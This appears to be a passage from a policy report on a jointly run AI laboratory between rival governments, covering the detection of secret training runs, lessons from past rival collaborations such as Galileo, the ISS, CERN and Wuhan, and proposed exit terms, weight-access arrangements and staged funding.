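All of these checks work best on large projects, but secret projects can shrink as training comes to need less compute. The next table starts with a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today and applies the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues assume, keeping the run's duration the same.

| Years from now | H100s needed | Approximate power | What an observer could see |
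|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 1 | 33,000 | 33 megawatts | Large cooling equipment |
| 2 | 11,000 | 11 megawatts | A site near the limit of reliable detection |
| 3 | 3,700 | 3.7 megawatts | One of thousands of mid-sized sites |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.2 megawatts | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |

A site that satellites would almost certainly find today could therefore be very hard to find in three years. Better chips would shrink the site further, and a government could spread the work over several small buildings. The limits on research that Scher and colleagues propose would be very hard to enforce, because much of the work on more efficient training needs only a few people and a modest number of chips.

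A joint laboratory makes the problem worse in one way because its staff learn the most efficient methods and a partner may also have the finished weights. A secret project that started from those weights would skip the most expensive part of the work.

Chip records lose much less of their value as costs fall, because inspectors can track each chip from the factory, even if a violation requires only a few. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the partners tracked all new chips, they would have to search only for those that existed when the agreement began. The partners would therefore benefit from starting a register early, even before they agree on limits, because every year without one adds millions of chips that they may have to find later.

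The partners could also make the joint laboratory much larger than anything either could hide. If a hidden site could have up to 100,000 H100s, a laboratory with a million would have at least ten times as much compute and would benefit from the same falling costs. A secret project could then overtake it only with a much better method or a head start from the shared weights. But the laboratory's size would not protect against a secret model that was less capable but still good enough to attack a power grid or help design a weapon.

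## Preparing for a partner to leave or be excluded

A partner that secretly builds a better model from the shared weights has little reason to stay in the laboratory. A partner may also be forced to leave because a government has imposed sanctions or refused a licence. Some earlier projects between rivals survived, while others ended in very different ways. The projects differ in what the partners shared, how much each side depended on the other, what went wrong, what remained and who gained.

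### Galileo and BeiDou

The EU built Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, partly to avoid depending on the American military's GPS. China agreed in 2003 to invest €200 million, a little under 6% of the €3.6 billion cost given in *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*. About a third of the money was for applications. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that one of the first three contracts covered navigation for Chinese fishing boats.

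The EU and China never agreed to share all of Galileo, which has an encrypted signal for police, armed forces and other government users. The *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2007) left that signal and all classified information to a separate agreement. The journalist Carstens reported that EU officials said China would not get access to the signal.

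China expected a say in how Galileo was run, through a temporary body called the Joint Undertaking. The EU closed that body at the end of 2006 and moved its work to an EU agency, which had no place for China. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes this to security concerns and the collapse of a plan for private companies to share the cost. China had little recourse under its treaty with the EU, which provided only for "friendly consultations" in a dispute and still wasn't in force in August 2007, almost four years after the signing.

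Neither side needed the other much, since China's money was a small part of Galileo's budget and China was already working on its own system, BeiDou, which began full global service in 2020. Gongling Sun, who represented a state-owned Chinese space company in Brussels, told a conference that "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". Chinese participation in other EU research fell for a time. China also planned to use a BeiDou frequency that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal, which would make it hard for Europe to jam BeiDou in a war without jamming its own signal. An American analyst at the conference thought this was revenge, although China had good military reasons to choose the frequency anyway.

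Europe kept sole control of Galileo's encrypted signal, and China ended up with a complete satellite navigation system of its own. The EU could have avoided some of the bitterness by attaching China's rights to Galileo itself, so that whichever body ran it next had to honor them.

### Apollo-Soyuz and the space station

John F. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon flight to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961 and again in 1963. Khrushchev declined because he worried that it would reveal too much about Soviet defence systems, according to ZNetwork. His son later said that Khrushchev had changed his mind by early November 1963, but Kennedy died that month.

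The Apollo-Soyuz mission of July 1975 avoided the problem by sharing far less. The two countries agreed on a docking system and each built its own half, so neither had to explain its rockets to the other. An American and a Soviet spacecraft stayed joined for about two days. Plans for another joint flight faded as relations got worse, and in 1982 Washington let the general agreement on space cooperation lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. The docking design remained useful after the agreement lapsed, and a later Soviet version connected American space shuttles to Russia's Mir station from 1995.

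The partners in the International Space Station depend on each other much more. The station has relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of its power and American gyroscopes help keep it pointing the right way. Between the last shuttle flight in 2011 and SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft. NASA suspended most other contact with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 but kept the station going. The partnership also survived the invasion of Ukraine, despite Russian threats to leave, and in 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028. Both sides gained a station that neither could easily have run alone. The United States is becoming less dependent on Russia, though, since American cargo craft have now raised the station's orbit too.

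China has never been a partner in the International Space Station, and the 2011 law that bars NASA from working bilaterally with China made it much harder for China to join. Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the provision, complained that the head of the White House science office had spent 21 days in China in one year and that Congress had heard very little about the agreements behind the trips. Planners of an AI project should take this complaint seriously.

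The Wolf Amendment interrupted even harmless work. NASA and China had a 1997 agreement on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity. *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (Kulacki, 2013) reports that they suspended work under it in 2011 and were resuming it in late 2013. Projects with several countries fared better because the law generally permits them, as Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* explains. China meanwhile built its own space station and finished the basic structure in 2022. Including a third country from the start might make an AI project easier to defend, although a future law could prohibit multinational projects too.

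### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists got to know each other through ordinary physics in the late 1970s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest account. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and strongly favours such contacts. In the early 1980s one of his predecessors, Harold Agnew, became the first Western visitor to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, the locks whose basic designs Washington had shared with Moscow. The US Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

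A formal exchange programme began in 1994. Hecker wanted to start with basic science to build trust, but the US government limited the work to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and six agencies oversaw it. In June 1998, at a civilian institute in Beijing, American and Chinese scientists demonstrated a complete system for guarding nuclear materials.

China and the United States both gained from their nuclear cooperation, but neither depended on the other to do its own work. Chinese institutes learned to guard and account for their nuclear materials. American visitors learned about the rock and depth of China's test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

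The programme collapsed in 1999 over allegations of espionage. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information on the W88, an American warhead. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design secrets, and alleged that laboratory visits had helped China target American scientists. Di Capua, a scientist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that everyone involved had recognised this risk and controlled it from the beginning, and that the committee had ignored how they did so. The Arms Control Association reported that Beijing denied stealing any nuclear secrets.

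An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded more cautiously that China had obtained secrets by espionage and had probably used them more to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel still advised the government to assess the value of the scientific contacts before giving them up. Hecker says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. China probably did steal secrets, but there is little public evidence that it got them through the exchange programme.

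China cut off the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When both sides tried to resume work in 2003, a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, first wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The general had personal reasons to insist, because many people in China believed the Cox Report and thought their own weapons scientists had merely copied others' work. Work with civilian institutes resumed, though the weapons scientists mostly stayed out of it. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, this work improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

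If the two governments had signed a short statement each year of what they had done and what each had gained, the general would already have had his letter. Partners in an AI project should write such a statement while they are still on good terms.

### CERN and Russia

CERN took almost three years to end its cooperation with Russia. It suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In spring 2023 its research teams stopped printing the names of Russian institutes on their papers. That December its council decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. Such agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one party gives six months' written notice, so the council could end this one without breaching it (CERN, 2023). Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely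 unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

The long delay gave people time to make arrangements. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war, and some could not safely go home because they had signed statements against their government. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 found posts in Europe or the United States. Those who left would stay listed as authors for a year, and roughly 100 doctoral students kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. By the final week, fewer than 350 scientists still had a Russian affiliation (The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024)).

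CERN could afford the break with Russia. It had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs, less than 0.2% of its budget, and equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had promised. Russian physicists lost more, because they have no comparable machine at home.

CERN kept one Russian connection through its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which is in Dubna, near Moscow, and has 16 member countries. Existing work continues, but CERN allows no new projects or people. Critics point out that Russia supplies nearly 80% of the institute's budget and 93% of its staff, so its international status made more difference than who works there.

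### The Wuhan laboratory

In October 2004, after the SARS epidemic, France agreed to help China build a laboratory of the highest safety level at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Such laboratories handle viruses like Ebola. French companies supplied the design and the containment equipment, and nine Chinese researchers each trained for three weeks in a similar laboratory in Lyon. In return, France expected joint research, places for about 50 French scientists, and a committee that would help choose and evaluate the research.

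The laboratory opened in February 2017. According to Laske and Massey's investigation for the French news site Mediapart, *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, no French researcher had taken up any of those places by May 2020. The committee had not met since June 2016, eight months before the opening. French officials had also asked what they could do if China broke its promises on safety standards, and their managers admitted that they had no leverage.

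China may not have been solely to blame. France refused repeated Chinese requests for virus samples, and the head of its medical research institute, INSERM, refused further technical support because France could no longer monitor the laboratory. Roselyne Bachelot, a former French health minister, said it was still unclear whether China had shut the French out or France had lost interest. The budget is also uncertain. In *Discours de M. Bernard Cazeneuve, Premier ministre à la cérémonie d'accréditation* (2017), the prime minister promised €1 million a year for five years, but INSERM's magazine reported €1 million for the whole period.

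The French government told parliament in January 2021 that a French technical expert had worked with the institute on risk and quality management since 2017 (Assemblée nationale's *Accord franco-chinois du 9 octobre 2004*). A Chinese scientist at the institute said that the laboratory met strict international requirements (Zhang 2020, in *Virologist*). The record of French access doesn't show whether the laboratory had anything to do with the origin of Covid-19, which is a separate and disputed question.

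China received its main benefit, a working building, before France was due to receive most of its own. That left France with little to withhold except virus samples, which it had good reasons never to send.

The same 2004 agreement led to a Pasteur institute in Shanghai, which French and Chinese organisations ran jointly until 2023. The state-run Global Times reported that both sides ended the arrangement amicably and were open to new forms of cooperation, and it rejected the idea that Chinese science was closing itself off.

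### Why some projects last

| Project | Mutual dependence | Military sensitivity | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Low | High for the encrypted signal | Two separate systems |
| Apollo-Soyuz | High, but only during the flight | Low, because the partners shared so little | A docking design |
| Space station | High | Moderate | The whole partnership |
| Nuclear laboratories | Low | Very high | Civilian work |
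| CERN and Russia | Low for CERN, higher for Russian physicists | Low | Work with Dubna |
| Wuhan laboratory | High for China until the building was finished, then low | High | Perhaps one French expert |

Mutual dependence is the explanation that best fits these cases. The International Space Station partnership and Russia's membership in ITER both survived the war in Ukraine, which ended most other scientific cooperation between Russia and the West. CERN could replace what Russia contributed, and it ended the cooperation. In Wuhan, cooperation faded once China no longer needed French help. But a partner can also use dependence as leverage, as Russia did when it threatened to leave the station. Neither China nor the United States would be wise to let its hospitals rely on a model that the other could switch off.

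A project's distance from military use only partly explains whether cooperation lasts. Particle physics has little military use, yet CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. The Joint Verification Experiment went well even though it involved nuclear weapons. Distance from military use does seem to protect a project from accusations of spying, since only the civilian part of the nuclear cooperation recovered.

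Leaders' support mostly helps projects start. Presidents Jacques Chirac and Hu Jintao backed the Wuhan laboratory, and four successive French presidents supported it, but that did not get French scientists into it. The nuclear exchange lost its strongest supporter in the Energy Department when Charles Curtis left in 1997. George W. Bush's administration and Barack Obama both favoured resuming it, but neither would put the general's two conditions in writing.

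These six cases can't prove a rule, but they are useful as a list of things that can go wrong. They are well known because they survived against the odds or ended in a quarrel, while many projects that finished on time attracted no attention. In most of the six cases, several causes also changed at once.

Making a project safe for either side to leave also makes it easy to leave. That risk is acceptable for joint tests and open models, because the work is cheap to restart. But a frontier laboratory might not last long enough to be worth building if both partners could leave with the model weights.

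### Exit terms for an AI project

The partners should agree on exit terms before they start, when neither knows who will want to leave. The table lists suggested terms for three kinds of project.

| | Joint test | Small open model | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side keeps | All tasks, settings and results | Weights, code and training records | The code and findings its licences cover, and an encrypted copy of the weights |
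| Who may run the last version | No shared model to run | Anyone | Both sides, in monitored data centres, for a fixed period |
| Notice | One month | Three months | One year, but sensitive new work stops at once |
| Staff | Finish marking and publish | Finish papers and theses | Paid transition and a guaranteed right to go home |

#### What each side keeps

The plan should work even if the partner does nothing to help after the split. The International Space Station treaty instead relies on the departing partner's help. If Canada, which built the station's robotic arm, leaves, it must give the United States the drawings, software, spare parts and anything else needed to keep the Canadian equipment working. Allies can rely on such a promise, but rivals should each have their own copy of what they need to continue from the first day and receive every update automatically.

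A partner that has a copy may still be unable to use it. To test this, each side could run the project for one week a year without the other's computers, passwords or staff, and fix whatever stopped working. The partners should also get export permission for these copies at the start, because a ministry is least likely to grant a licence during the dispute that made the copy necessary.

The Galileo treaty provided that intellectual property rights would survive its termination, and an AI contract should do the same. The contract should also let each side keep using the other's background software to run the existing model, but not to train a successor. ITER's treaty requires a member that withdraws to pay its full share of the construction costs. An AI project is shorter and changes faster, so it would be fairer to make a departing partner pay only for the stage in progress.

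#### Who may run the last shared model

If the model's weights are open, both partners can keep using it after a split, so they don't have to settle who keeps access. Arranging this for a closed model is much harder. If the partners split the decryption key in two, either can stop the other from restarting the model, which a government could use as a threat. They could instead split the key into three shares, any two of which unlock the weights, and give the third to a trustee in a country both accept. For, say, two years after a split, the trustee would release its share to either side, but only for the last version both had approved. This would give hospitals and other users time to switch, but both governments would probably put pressure on the trustee.

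Neither side can take back weights that the other has decrypted, so the partners should share a model only if each could tolerate the other keeping and retraining it after a quarrel. This condition would rule out many designs for a frontier laboratory, so the partners should apply it before training starts.

The duty to disclose safety findings should also outlast the split, for as long as either side runs the last shared model.

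#### Notice

Either party could end the Galileo treaty with three months' notice, while a country that leaves the International Space Station has to give a year's notice. A long notice period protects the staff and the users of a model, but it also lets a departing partner spend months collecting the newest methods. An AI agreement should let routine work continue for the full notice period but end access to unreleased models and new training methods on the day either side gives notice.

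Governments may give no notice. The United States could add a partner to the Entity List overnight, and a Chinese ministry could order an institute to stop sharing data the same day. The contract should treat a forced stop as no-fault, so that a partner doesn't owe damages for obeying its own law. It should also set conditions for resuming work. CERN's agreement with Russia had an end date, and a two- or three-year term would give AI partners a similar chance to part without either having to accuse the other.

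#### Staff

Researchers may suffer most if a partnership ends suddenly. The US-China science agreement now includes some protections for them, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. Each government promises its best efforts to let the other's people and equipment in and out promptly, and neither should arbitrarily detain researchers or ban them from leaving the country. The agreement doesn't cover AI development, but a new contract could borrow the wording.

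Employers could also promise six months' salary after a split. Doctoral students working on open models could keep authorship rights and data access for a year, as at CERN. Those who need a closed model would have to finish their work in a supervised room or change subject, so it would be better for students not to base a thesis on one. The partners should also keep records of who saw what. Suspicion fell on individual scientists after the Cox Report, and good records can clear people who are wrongly suspected as well as help identify anyone responsible.

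### Stages that pay for themselves

The best protection is to arrange the work so that, whenever the project stops, each side has already received its money's worth. For example, two institutes might plan three stages and each pay half the cost.

| Stage | Each side spends | Each side keeps | Value to each side | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared safety tests | €1 million | Tests and results | €1.5 million | €0.5 million |
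| 2. Small open model | €4 million | Weights, code and training records | €5 million | €1.5 million |
| 3. Larger open model | €10 million | The same for a better model | €12 million | €3.5 million |

Neither institute loses if the project ends after a completed stage, but both could lose a lot if it ends during the last one. If one partner left just before the larger model was ready, and the unfinished work was worthless, each side would have spent €10 million on that stage and lost €8.5 million overall.

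The partners could divide the last stage into five parts of €2 million each. If each part produced something usable worth €2.4 million, such as a cleaned dataset or a working intermediate version, the most either partner could be down overall would be €0.5 million, just before the first delivery. By the third part, neither could end up worse off than if it had never started. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, and more frequent deliveries take up staff time, but even two or three parts would help a great deal.

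Both sides also have to benefit at about the same time. In Wuhan, a fairer sequence would have tied each delivery of equipment to a step in French access. For instance, the first French researchers could have started work during the trial period, before the last technical support arrived. In an AI project, a partner that supplies chips could release them month by month as the other delivers test data.

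### Early signs of failure

In most of these cases, signs of trouble appeared well before the collaboration ended. The French-Chinese committee had stopped meeting before the Wuhan laboratory opened. Officials narrowed the nuclear scientists' topics years before the Cox Report, and in 1994 Chinese visitors who had opened their own test site asked to see the American one and were refused.

Partners can watch for three things in particular:

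- Delayed access. Visas, accounts or visits that used to take weeks begin to take months, or a promised post stays empty.
- One-way data flow. One side delivers what it promised and the other sends excuses or incomplete files.
- Rising political conditions. Officials who had no role at the start now want to approve topics, names or publications.

A simple log of deliveries and delays makes signs that a partner may be withdrawing easier to see and harder to deny. If each side promised ten datasets in a year, and one has delivered nine and the other three, the partners can discuss the gap without questioning anyone's motives. A single delay shouldn't trigger a crisis, since a slow visa may only mean that a consulate is overworked.

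The contract should specify what happens when a partner falls behind. For example, if either side is more than three months late on an important commitment, or if the steering committee misses two meetings in a row, the next stage does not begin until both sides have caught up. The partner that has kept its promises then doesn't need to make threats, and it still has something the other wants.
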